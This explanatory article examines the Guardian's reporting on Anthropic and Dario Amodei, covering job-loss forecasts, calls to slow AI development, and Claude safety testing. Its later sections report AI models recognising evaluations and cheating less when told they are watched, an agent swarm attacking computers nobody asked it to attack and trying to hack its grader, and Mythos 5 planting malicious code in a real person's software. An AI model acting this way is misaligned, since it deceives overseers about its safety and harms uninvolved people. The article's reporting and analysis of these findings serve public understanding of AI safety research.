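# The Guardian's coverage of Anthropic and Dario Amodei

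## Anthropic and the Guardian's reporting on it

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops Claude, a family of AI models and the chatbot built on them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned for years that AI could do enormous harm, while his company builds some of the most powerful AI. The Guardian, a British newspaper with a large American readership, prints those warnings at length and has asked more than once whether they help Anthropic sell its products.

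Readers of this coverage have to distinguish between Anthropic's claims about its models and motives, the judgements of those claims by outsiders whom reporters quote, and the Guardian's own view, which it states openly in editorials and less openly in headlines and adjectives. Much of what people remember the Guardian saying is something Anthropic said and the Guardian reported.

### The company and its founders

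Amodei trained as a physicist, took a doctorate at Princeton on the behaviour of neural circuits, and worked at Baidu and Google. In 2016 he joined OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, and where he became vice-president of research. His sister Daniela managed safety and policy work there. They left with several colleagues at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021, with Dario as chief executive and Daniela as president.

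Anthropic's founders started the company out of worry about rapid AI progress, but they had already done a good deal to bring that progress about. Anthropic's essay *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that in 2019 members of the founding team developed "scaling laws", which showed that AI models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. They then led the training of GPT-3, which the essay calls arguably the first modern large language model.

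Some of Anthropic's first funding came from people close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Many of its members rank AI catastrophe among the world's gravest problems. According to the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion site, Anthropic raised $124m in its first funding round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing funder of research on catastrophic risks, led the round. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, a major donor to the movement's causes, took part, as did Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, so not all the investors came from the movement. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested about $500m. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then effective altruism's most famous donor and later went to prison for fraud. These ties make it likelier that the founders' fears predate their commercial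 interest in voicing them, though they don't show that the fears are correct.

Anthropic calls itself "an AI safety and research company" on its website (*Making AI systems you can rely on*), and its accounts are those of a very large software business. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) describes the prospectus that the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, and its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3bn, up from $1.2bn a year earlier. Of its $80.7bn net loss in the same period, $72.4bn was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes convertible into shares. The shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3bn, the largest in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The share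 price briefly valued the company at more than $2tn.

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from other businesses. The investment researchers PitchBook (2026) put the share at 80% in June, with more than a thousand customers each paying over $1m a year. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited the company's lead over OpenAI largely to its early focus on such customers. This matters for the argument about motives because a bank or a hospital that buys an AI model wants one that won't embarrass it, so a reputation for caution is worth money. Anthropic says openly on its website that building trustworthy systems is a shared responsibility, "and the market agrees".

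### Why a company that fears AI builds it

Anthropic's case for building frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, starts from its March 2023 forecast that AI might equal or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within a decade. It said the computing power that went into the largest models had been growing tenfold a year. The company acknowledged that this picture could be completely wrong and that working on AI might have biased its judgement. It would have preferred a transition that took centuries, but thought it had to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for".

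The essay next argues that nobody knows how to make very powerful systems behave well reliably. This is the problem of alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend. The essay explains the difficulty with chess, where a novice can rarely spot a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's. People supervising a system more able than themselves would be in the novice's position. The essay also describes a separate danger, that fast progress could disrupt employment, economies and the balance of power between states, and that competition could push companies or governments into using untrustworthy systems.

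Anthropic says it builds powerful models because researchers can't do the necessary safety work on weak ones. The worst failures may appear only in systems near human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains a model to criticise and revise its answers against a written set of principles. Researchers also have to learn how each method holds up as models grow. And if large models do prove very dangerous, demonstrating that will require a large model.

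Anthropic acknowledges in the essay that safety research that depends on frontier models may hasten the arrival of dangerous ones, and calls its way of handling this "a balancing act". As an example of restraint, it says it trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to deploy it only when the gap between Claude and publicly available AI had narrowed. That policy suited a company that didn't want to set the pace. By June 2026 Axios described Anthropic as being in "pole position", and a leading company can't wait for others to catch up without giving up its lead. Anthropic has still held back models since the first Claude, most famously Claude Mythos, which it withheld from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability.

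Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the research fails. The essay describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods largely suffice. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but hard scientific work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people can't control a system much cleverer than they are, and Anthropic's task would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm". Frightening statements about its own products were therefore part of the plan from early on. A company would make such statements if it believed the essay, but also if it had noticed how much attention they attract. The statements alone can't show which is true of Anthropic, and what it gives up for the sake of safety is better evidence.

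Amodei's position is less fatalistic than a short quotation can make it seem. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that its institutions might not be mature enough to wield it. But in the same essay he criticized "doomerism", by which he means treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and called the belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling.

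The obvious objection concerns incentives. Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the 2023 essay, complained that it did not discuss what the founders, funders, employees and the organisation itself stood to gain from going faster. He thought the claim that Anthropic would resist those pressures "needs extended justification". He also asked why rival laboratories would take any notice of its safety research. The objection has gained force as the sums of money have grown. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026), a long article in the magazine The New World, appeared six days after the share offering. Its standfirst contrasts the company's "pious claims about averting an AI apocalypse" with a flotation and a pace of development that bring one closer.

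Anthropic replies that it wants a "race to the top", in which developers have to compete on safety. It also points to its own structure. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust helps elect the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI safety, is doubtful about the trust. He says the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it seems to be a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety. He also reads the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively more capable AI systems, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, a legal filing now documents the incentive to accelerate that Matuschak describes.

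The prospectus also counts against the simplest version of the marketing charge. If Anthropic saw fear mainly as a way to raise its price, the prospectus was the place to emphasize the danger. Nolan found warnings of "existential risks to society" in it, next to promises of an "age of miracles", but Mowshowitz thought it mentioned the existential danger only briefly and played it down considerably to sound like a normal company.

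### The kinds of article and what they can show

The Guardian was writing about Anthropic by July 2023, when Dan Milmo, one of its technology editors, reported the release of Claude 2 and presented it as a rival to ChatGPT. In April 2024 Alex Hern covered Anthropic's research on bypassing chatbots' safety training by filling a prompt with examples of bad behaviour. Articles focused on the company itself and its chief executive come mostly from 2025 and 2026.

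News reports by Milmo, Nick Robins-Early and others form the base of the coverage. They are good evidence of what Anthropic said, when it said it and who disagreed, but weaker evidence that what it said is true. Many of the striking stories about Claude come from system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models to describe the models' abilities and safety tests. A system card can run to hundreds of pages, and a reporter has room for two or three findings, usually the strangest. To understand what a finding means, a reader has to check the card for the conditions under which the model behaved that way, and the card is written by the company that sells the model.

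Robert Booth's interviews give Anthropic's people far more space. They show what a speaker believes, or at least wants the public to think he believes, and in what order of importance. Scrutiny depends on the interviewer's questions and on whom else he quotes. Explainers answer basic questions about a story already in the news. They are useful for definitions and chronology but seldom contain new reporting.

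Aisha Down, who covers artificial intelligence for the paper, has written about the company more critically and at greater length. For a feature like hers, a writer can check Anthropic's account with people who have no stake in it, which a same-day report rarely leaves time to do. The writer also chooses the question, which shapes what the feature includes. In April 2026, Down was the guest on a Guardian podcast episode, *Mythos* (Sample, Finlay and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the question of whether fears over the new model are "panic or PR".

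TechScape, the weekly technology newsletter by the US tech editor Blake Montgomery, mixes reporting with his own commentary and has a looser tone. Signed opinion pieces express their writers' own views, as when the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *The Anthropic 'Fable' saga proves* that "we have opened the AI Pandora's box". Only the unsigned editorials, under the heading "The Guardian view", state the newspaper's position.

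The Guardian's description of Anthropic has changed over time. In October 2025, a news report used the neutral description "San Francisco-based". By April 2026, the paper was using the phrase "widely seen as" to describe Anthropic's reputation for responsibility. The phrase doesn't specify who holds that view, and it shouldn't be read as the paper's endorsement, especially since the "panic or PR" podcast came out the same month. In June, Montgomery wrote in *Anthropic surges as OpenAI struggles to keep up* of the company's "meteoric rise, both theological and financial", a phrase that conveys some skepticism and perhaps admiration.

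A few phrases from different kinds of articles are weak evidence of a change in attitude. Some of the difference is due to fame, since reporters say where a company is based when readers may not have heard of it.

### The newspaper's own interests

The Scott Trust owns Guardian Media Group, which publishes the Guardian. The trust exists to secure the paper's financial and editorial independence, and no private proprietor or outside shareholder receives a dividend. This ownership removes one common source of pressure on the paper's business coverage.

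The Guardian has made agreements with at least two AI companies, neither of them Anthropic. On 14 February 2025 OpenAI (2025) and Guardian Media Group announced a "strategic partnership" that brings Guardian journalism into ChatGPT, which then had 300 million weekly users. ChatGPT users receive summaries and extracts credited to the paper. Press Gazette, which covers the British news trade, reported that the Guardian is paid for this use and may use OpenAI's technology in-house. Engadget's *The Guardian is the latest news organization to partner with OpenAI* mentions a 2024 partnership with ProRata, whose system lets AI platforms attribute their answers to sources and share revenue with content owners.

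The Guardian thus earns money from Anthropic's best-known competitor, so a reader might suspect it of treating OpenAI gently or Anthropic harshly. The headline on Montgomery's June newsletter, with Anthropic surging and OpenAI struggling, did not favour OpenAI, but a single headline doesn't settle the matter. Like every publisher, the paper also gains if AI companies have to pay for the writing they use, which sets it somewhat at odds with the whole industry, including Anthropic.

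Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of the Guardian's coverage of Anthropic that counts the articles, records whom they quote and compares their tone with that of other newspapers. The articles discussed here were chosen because they cover the main episodes of 2025 and 2026. They can show what the Guardian reported each time and how well it matched the documents, but not how often the newspaper is sceptical or credulous.

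## Warnings about lost jobs and loss of control

In his best-known warning, Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise American unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Those figures are the column's paraphrase, but it quoted him directly describing a future in which "cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year" and 20% of people have no job. He said AI companies and governments should stop "sugar-coating" what was coming, and he floated a "token tax" of perhaps 3% on the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models.

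The Guardian's first response was mild. In his June 2025 newsletter, Montgomery expected AI to reformulate such jobs. The following month, the newspaper published an editorial on the graduate jobs crunch that didn't mention Amodei or Anthropic. The Guardian (2025) cited the job-search site Indeed, which had found 33% fewer advertised jobs for recent British graduates than a year earlier. The editorial blamed part of the squeeze on employers' general caution and said only that AI "may be beginning" to affect the lowest rungs of professional careers. Guardian columnist Peter Lewis was harsher in 2026, complaining that Amodei had "blithely predicted" the destruction of up to half of these jobs "yet carries on regardless".

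In January 2026 the Guardian summarised Amodei's forecast as 20% unemployment within five years, omitting the 10% at the lower end of his range. In November 2026 the United States had 6.9 million unemployed people and an unemployment rate of 4.0%, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes the official figures. That implies a labour force of about 172.5 million. If it stayed that size, 10% unemployment would mean about 17.3 million people out of work, 10.4 million more than in November, and 20% would mean 34.5 million, or 27.6 million more. The 10% that the Guardian left out is the level of a severe recession, which the United States reached after the 2008 financial crisis. American unemployment hasn't reached 20% since the Depression of the 1930s.

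### How the jobs forecast has fared

A year after the interview, Amodei had changed his emphasis. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that he discussed the Jevons paradox on stage in New York on 5 May 2026 with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. The Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that as steam engines burned coal more efficiently, total coal consumption rose, because people found more uses for the cheaper power. Amodei applied the idea to a job that AI automates by 90%. The worker then spends the whole day on the remaining 10% and becomes about ten times as productive. By that arithmetic, employment stays level only if customers want about ten times as much of the work.

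Amodei himself raised the main objection, that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and so the economy might not adjust smoothly. Lichtenberg suggested that Amodei's tone had changed either because evidence had changed his mind or because talk of a bloodbath had become politically damaging for Anthropic.

Amodei's next essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), suggests that his underlying view had changed less than his tone. He called significant and enduring job loss "a decent possibility" and said it might be intrinsic to a technology that broadly replicates human cognition. In a footnote, he added that the pace of AI may overwhelm the Jevons paradox. He wanted governments to measure displacement better, pay wage insurance to people who have to take lower-paid jobs, and give employers tax incentives to keep staff. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he thought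 a universal basic income might become necessary, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. He denied trying to be a "prophet of doom". Critics such as David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of fearmongering.

The evidence most awkward for Amodei came from Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, who published an essay in July drawing on 18 months of the company's internal research. McCrory found no material rise in American unemployment because of AI. The rate in June was 4.2%, and there were roughly as many job openings as unemployed people. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasted the essay with Amodei's warnings.

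McCrory also compared workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers whose jobs include few such tasks. Unemployment had not worsened in the first group relative to the second. This comparison is more useful than the national rate, which can stay flat while AI destroys jobs in one occupation and a boom creates them in another. McCrory attributed the result to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities. He found no job in the US government's catalogue of occupations for which Claude handles every task, and complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its mistakes.

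The one sign of trouble McCrory found was that hiring of young workers in the most exposed occupations had slowed over the past year. Amodei's forecast was about these workers, and the slowdown may not show up in unemployment figures for a while, because a firm can stop recruiting graduates without laying anyone off. McCrory still didn't expect AI to have noticeably raised unemployment a year later, in July 2027.

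The latest official figures are mixed. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected 90,000 new jobs that month, and that revisions took another 78,000 off the September and October totals. The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0%. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) attributes the fall to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year.

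A low rate can thus leave out some people who have given up looking for work, but far too few to make the forecast accurate so far. If that million had stayed in the labour force and all been unemployed, the rate would be about 4.6%. November's job losses also don't look much like the ones Amodei described. Rainey lists the largest as 31,000 in leisure and hospitality, while manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI.

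The fastest version of the forecast, in which all this happened within a year, has failed. The slowest version runs until May 2030. For unemployment to reach 10% by then, the number of unemployed Americans would have to rise by about 250,000 a month from November 2026. For it to reach 20%, the number would have to rise by about 660,000 a month. Unemployment below 10% in the spring of 2030 would clearly count against Amodei's figures. Evidence against them could appear earlier. If workers exposed to AI were still doing no worse than others at the end of 2028, nearly the whole effect would have to occur in less than a year and a half.

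A rise in unemployment to 10% wouldn't by itself prove Amodei right, because an ordinary recession could cause it. He described to Axios a future with both mass unemployment and very fast growth, so a slump in which output also fell wouldn't support his forecast. His prediction about entry-level jobs is harder to test because he didn't give a baseline or define an entry-level job.

His later wording is even harder to prove wrong. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him in January as thinking that AI "will disrupt" half of these jobs within one to five years. "Will" is firmer than the earlier "could", but AI can disrupt a job without eliminating it, so almost any future would fit the claim. Amodei could also say that his warnings led people to prevent the damage. That would be a fair defence if he could show who acted and what it changed.

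### *The Adolescence of Technology*

The January quotation comes from the long essay that Milmo reported for the Guardian that month under the headline *Wake up to the risks of AI, they are almost here*. Milmo conveyed its main argument faithfully, covering Amodei's definition of powerful AI, the possibility that it would arrive within one to two years, the "trap" that AI's economic rewards create, and the hopeful ending.

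Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner across most relevant fields and can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can. It can also work alone on a task for days or weeks, as a capable employee would. Its developer could run millions of copies at once, each taking in information and acting perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The dangers he goes on to describe assume a system that meets this whole definition, which excludes a chatbot that writes excellent essays but can't stay on a task for more than an hour.

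Amodei wrote that such a system could be one to two years away but "could also be considerably further out". He called the chance of it coming in one to two years "decent" and the chance of it coming in the next few years "very strong", which is hard to reconcile with his warning that nothing in the essay was meant "to communicate certainty or even likelihood". He gave a separate estimate of one to two years for the point at which one generation of AI might build the next by itself. By June, in the policy essay, he thought powerful AI likely if the trend continued for "only a year or two longer". He still put it about as far away as he had five months earlier, but he was more confident.

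Amodei organises the dangers by asking what a national security adviser would fear if 50 million such geniuses suddenly appeared somewhere in the world. They might have hostile aims of their own. Terrorists might use them to cause destruction, or a dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Even a peaceful country of geniuses might put much of the workforce out of a job, and the speed of change might destabilise societies in unforeseen ways.

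Amodei's argument about hostile aims is narrower than the headlines suggest. He rejects the claim that training will inevitably lead powerful AI to seek power, because it treats "a vague conceptual argument" as proof. He argues that AI models are unpredictable and already behave strangely in tests, and he expects some of that behaviour to be persistent and some to be destructive. The danger, in his view, is a very capable system that combines both and is hard to control. He thinks this could happen, but denies that first principles show it is even probable.

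The trap Amodei describes is that AI promises so much money and power that societies will find it very hard to restrain. His own company is pursuing that money and power, so this is partly a confession. The Guardian's report omitted his remedies, though he had set out to write a "battle plan" as well as a warning. Fortune (2026) highlighted his case for progressive taxation, either general or aimed at the outsize profits he expects AI companies to make. He told billionaires that if they didn't support a good version of such a tax, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". A reader trying to judge his motives would want to know that he had proposed taxing his own industry. Without the remedies, his hopeful ending also seems like a matter of temperament. He thought "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully, and most of the essay is about what they should do.

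### The Kaplan interview

Booth had explored the most extreme of these possibilities a month earlier. In *The biggest decision yet* (December 2025) he interviewed Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and co-founder, about recursive self-improvement. Kaplan expected that between 2027 and 2030 people would have to decide whether to let AI systems train their own successors. He called allowing this "the ultimate risk" because nobody could say where the process would end.

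Kaplan described two dangers. The first was that people might lose control of AI systems or stop understanding what the systems were doing. The second was that someone might use obedient systems to grab power. Better alignment would help with the first danger but could worsen the second, because a would-be dictator wants a perfectly obedient system. Kaplan also told Booth that AI would be capable of most white-collar work within two or three years. His claim was about ability, and McCrory's findings show how far employment can lag behind it.

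The interview is more useful than a list of warnings because Booth included reasons for doubt. He reported scepticism about AI's benefits at work, where people sometimes have to correct its poor output. Kaplan admitted that progress could plateau and that the AI of December 2025 might be the best there would ever be, although he didn't believe it. If progress did stop there, people would never face the decision.

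Kaplan now seems to have conceded too much to the doubters. Booth cited independent research that found the length of task AI could complete was doubling every seven months, which is roughly threefold growth in a year. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the doubling time was about 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth in a year. METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 publicly available models had reached as much as 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. A 50% success rate would be too low for an employee, and most of the tasks involve software. The figures are therefore strong evidence against a plateau in software work, but weaker evidence about the rest of the economy.

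By its own account, Anthropic was also ahead of Kaplan's dates. In June 2026 the company said that Claude wrote 80% of its code and proposed research directions, Semafor reported. By September Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry, including at Anthropic. Claude was not yet designing its successors unaided. But parts of the decision that Kaplan had said society would face in 2027 or later had already become ordinary engineering practice, without any real public decision.

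### The calls to slow down

Eight months before he called on the industry to slow down, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argued that if companies in democracies agreed to hold back, authoritarian governments would carry on and nobody could make them stop.

Anthropic had already suggested in June that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It attached conditions, including its rivals' agreement and a means of enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that the suggestion came days after Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public, and that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing".

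Amodei (2026) went further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had become convinced over the previous few months that developers must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

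His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with an employee's access, so that others can verify its promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with governments helping where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. This last step only partly answers his January objection, since he still offers no assurance that China would agree.

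He also said he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. This fits the argument Anthropic had made since its founding, that safety research needs powerful models. It also means the company recommends slowing down only now that it has built them.

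Others in the industry changed course too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) covered Amodei's essay alongside a petition to the US government from more than 1,000 AI workers and support for a voluntary slowdown from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

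On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still thought stopping altogether was infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

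The delay is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than another essay, because the company gives something up by delaying. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic chose the length itself, and the effect may be slight. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wanted the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz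 (2026) objected instead that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Other outlets reported these calls promptly. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covered the delay for Axios on the day Amodei announced it. Guardian reports on the September and November essays are hard to find, though the paper may well have published some. Someone who knew Anthropic's position only from the Guardian's earlier articles, Booth's interview and Milmo's report, would expect the decision about self-improving AI to come in 2027 at the earliest, and wouldn't know that Amodei now wants the industry to slow down.

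## Claude's safety tests, Mythos and the charge of marketing

Nobody can check Amodei's forecasts until their dates arrive, but outsiders can test some of Anthropic's claims about its existing models. In September 2025 the company disclosed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognized some of its safety tests as tests, which cast doubt on the model's good results. In April 2026 it announced that Claude Mythos was too good at hacking for public release, which made the model sound powerful and drew the charge of marketing. The Guardian covered both announcements.

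### The test that Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed

Milmo's October 2025 report took its headline, "I think you're testing me", from Claude's words during a test for political sycophancy, which checks whether a model will endorse whatever political opinion the user puts forward. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reproduces the exchange. The user stated a strong opinion, Claude replied with some nuance, and the user at once switched to the opposite opinion and confessed to being closed-minded. The third time this happened, Claude objected that people don't change their minds that way. It wrote that the user was probably testing it and that it would prefer honesty about what was going on.

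Anthropic's auditing agent, an AI system that tests other AI systems, played the user in place of a person. Anthropic itself called the test "somewhat clumsy", and Milmo reported that description. According to the headline, Claude had asked "testers to come clean", which suggests researchers caught in a deception.

Remarks or refusals of this kind appeared in about 13% of the transcripts that the automated auditor produced, mostly in scenarios that were deliberately unusual or implausible. Milmo gave the figure correctly, but he wrote that Anthropic had conducted the tests with the UK government's AI Security Institute and the non-profit Apollo Research, which in fact ran their own tests and got different rates. The institute found that the model mentioned a possible evaluation, unprompted, 16.6% of the time, against 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo counted unambiguous references to evaluation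 in 58% of its cases, against 22% for an earlier Opus model. The rates for the same model ranged from 13% to 58%, so the choice of scenario matters a great deal, and none of these numbers measures how often Claude suspects a test in general.

The report matches the document on its main points, but two slips change the meaning. Anthropic wrote that the model was "generally highly safe along the dimensions that we studied", which included deception, sycophancy and cooperation with misuse. The Guardian inserted "evaluation awareness" in brackets before "dimensions". With that edit, the sentence means that the model was safe in the one respect that was worrying Anthropic. The Guardian also wrote that a model's awareness of a test could lead people to underrate its ability to do damage. Anthropic had written "risk", which depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Its concern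 was that a model might behave well in a test and worse outside it.

### Why noticing a test weakens a good result

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. Safety researchers watch a model in some situations to infer how it will behave in others. A car can't notice that it is in a crash test, as Anthropic pointed out, but a language model sometimes can tell that it is being tested. The inference fails if the model behaves better when it suspects a test.

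An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of tempting situations it believes are real, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 13% of the tests, researchers will measure a harm rate of 8.7%, close to the true rate. If it suspects 96% of them, they will measure 0.4% and think the model is 25 times safer than it is.

A model may be suspicious without saying so, so researchers can't solve the problem by discarding the transcripts in which it voices suspicion. Anthropic therefore examined Sonnet 4.5's internal activity and found patterns that correspond to ideas such as fake or suspicious content. These patterns had grown stronger during training. When Anthropic suppressed such patterns and ran the tests again, the model misbehaved more often in some of them, mainly by going along with harmful requests. But even in the worst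 case it did no worse than the two earlier Claude models used for comparison. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained only part of the model's improvement.

Milmo left this experiment out, though it is the best evidence in the document on whether the good results were real. Transformer broke the story in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, which described the experiment and concluded that the findings did not suggest a secretly misaligned model. Some doubt remains, because suppressing a few patterns may not remove all of a model's evaluation awareness. Apollo said it could not rule out that such awareness partly explained the low rates of deception it had measured.

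Anthropic wrote that a human reader would also have found the scenarios in question suspicious, and that noticing them took no superhuman ability. In saying so, it discouraged the cynical view that a model clever enough to recognise a test is good publicity.

### Evaluation awareness since then

Anthropic called the finding an urgent sign that it needed more realistic tests. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicions that it was being tested, and did so significantly more than earlier models, although with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. In December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

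The 13% and 96% figures measure different things, so they don't show a rise. The older figure counts remarks and refusals in Anthropic's own audit. The newer one counts cases in another organisation's test where the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, whether or not it then dismissed the idea. Still, a researcher who excluded all such cases would have almost none left to study.

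Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 was much lower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts it at 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Investigators read the model's internal activity and count a transcript if awareness of a test seems to have shaped a concrete choice. According to cheema, Anthropic hardly estimates how far, or in which direction, the model's behaviour changed. The criticism is fair, since the Sonnet 4.5 experiment addressed that question.

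A small outside experiment suggests the effect can now be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it tended to cheat, then added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% of attempts to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The experiment also involved telling the models about the test, which isn't the same as letting them guess.

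Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into software maintained by a real person unconnected to the test. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said real people would suffer. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

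### Three Guardian articles on Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a product's developers don't know about. Anthropic kept the model from the public and shared it through Project Glasswing, which let companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase repair their software first.

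Aisha Down wrote in her feature on the announcement that it was unclear whether Anthropic had built "the machine god", but more apparent that the company was "brilliant at marketing". She also quoted Jameison O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, which means attacking systems to find their weaknesses. O'Reilly said that some of the company's claims, such as the thousands of zero-days, were not that significant for real-world security. But he also called Mythos "a real development" and said Anthropic "was right to treat it seriously", so his comments don't support the view that Mythos was a stunt.

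In his newsletter of 14 April, *AI companies make powerful tech*, Montgomery (2026) quoted Down and O'Reilly and gave his own opinion more freely. He compared Anthropic with Apple, which had a transformative product and a genius for making people want it. "Nothing sparks a stronger desire than withholding," he wrote. He recalled that in 2019, when Amodei was a senior researcher at OpenAI, the company had called its text generator GPT-2 too dangerous to release. He said those fears now look quaint and expected the fears about Mythos to fade in the same way.

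The GPT-2 comparison is a reason to distrust announcements of this kind, but it is little evidence about Mythos, because a warning about a strong model can be right even if an earlier one about a weak model was wrong. Montgomery also described Mythos as a model focused on cybersecurity, but it is a general-purpose model that turned out to be very good at hacking. This matters because other developers' general-purpose models can be expected to become very good at it too.

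In its editorial of 23 April, The Guardian (2026) took the danger more seriously than either writer had. It opened by saying that Mythos "turns computers into crime scenes". It presented the model's abilities as Anthropic's claims in one sentence, then stated as fact in the next that the model had acted autonomously. Its main concern was power, because a private company had decided which organisations would get to repair their systems first, and the 40 named so far were all American. After reports that week of unauthorised access to the model, the paper asked whether any company could be trusted with it. It feared that, without international coordination, the internet would split into rival security alliances.

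The editorial was also sceptical, noting that Anthropic's PR had shaped the story as much as the technology had, and that researchers had achieved similar feats with smaller, cheaper models. But its argument about power doesn't depend on Mythos being unique, because the question of who controls such models becomes more pressing if several companies will soon have them.

### Danger, computing capacity or publicity

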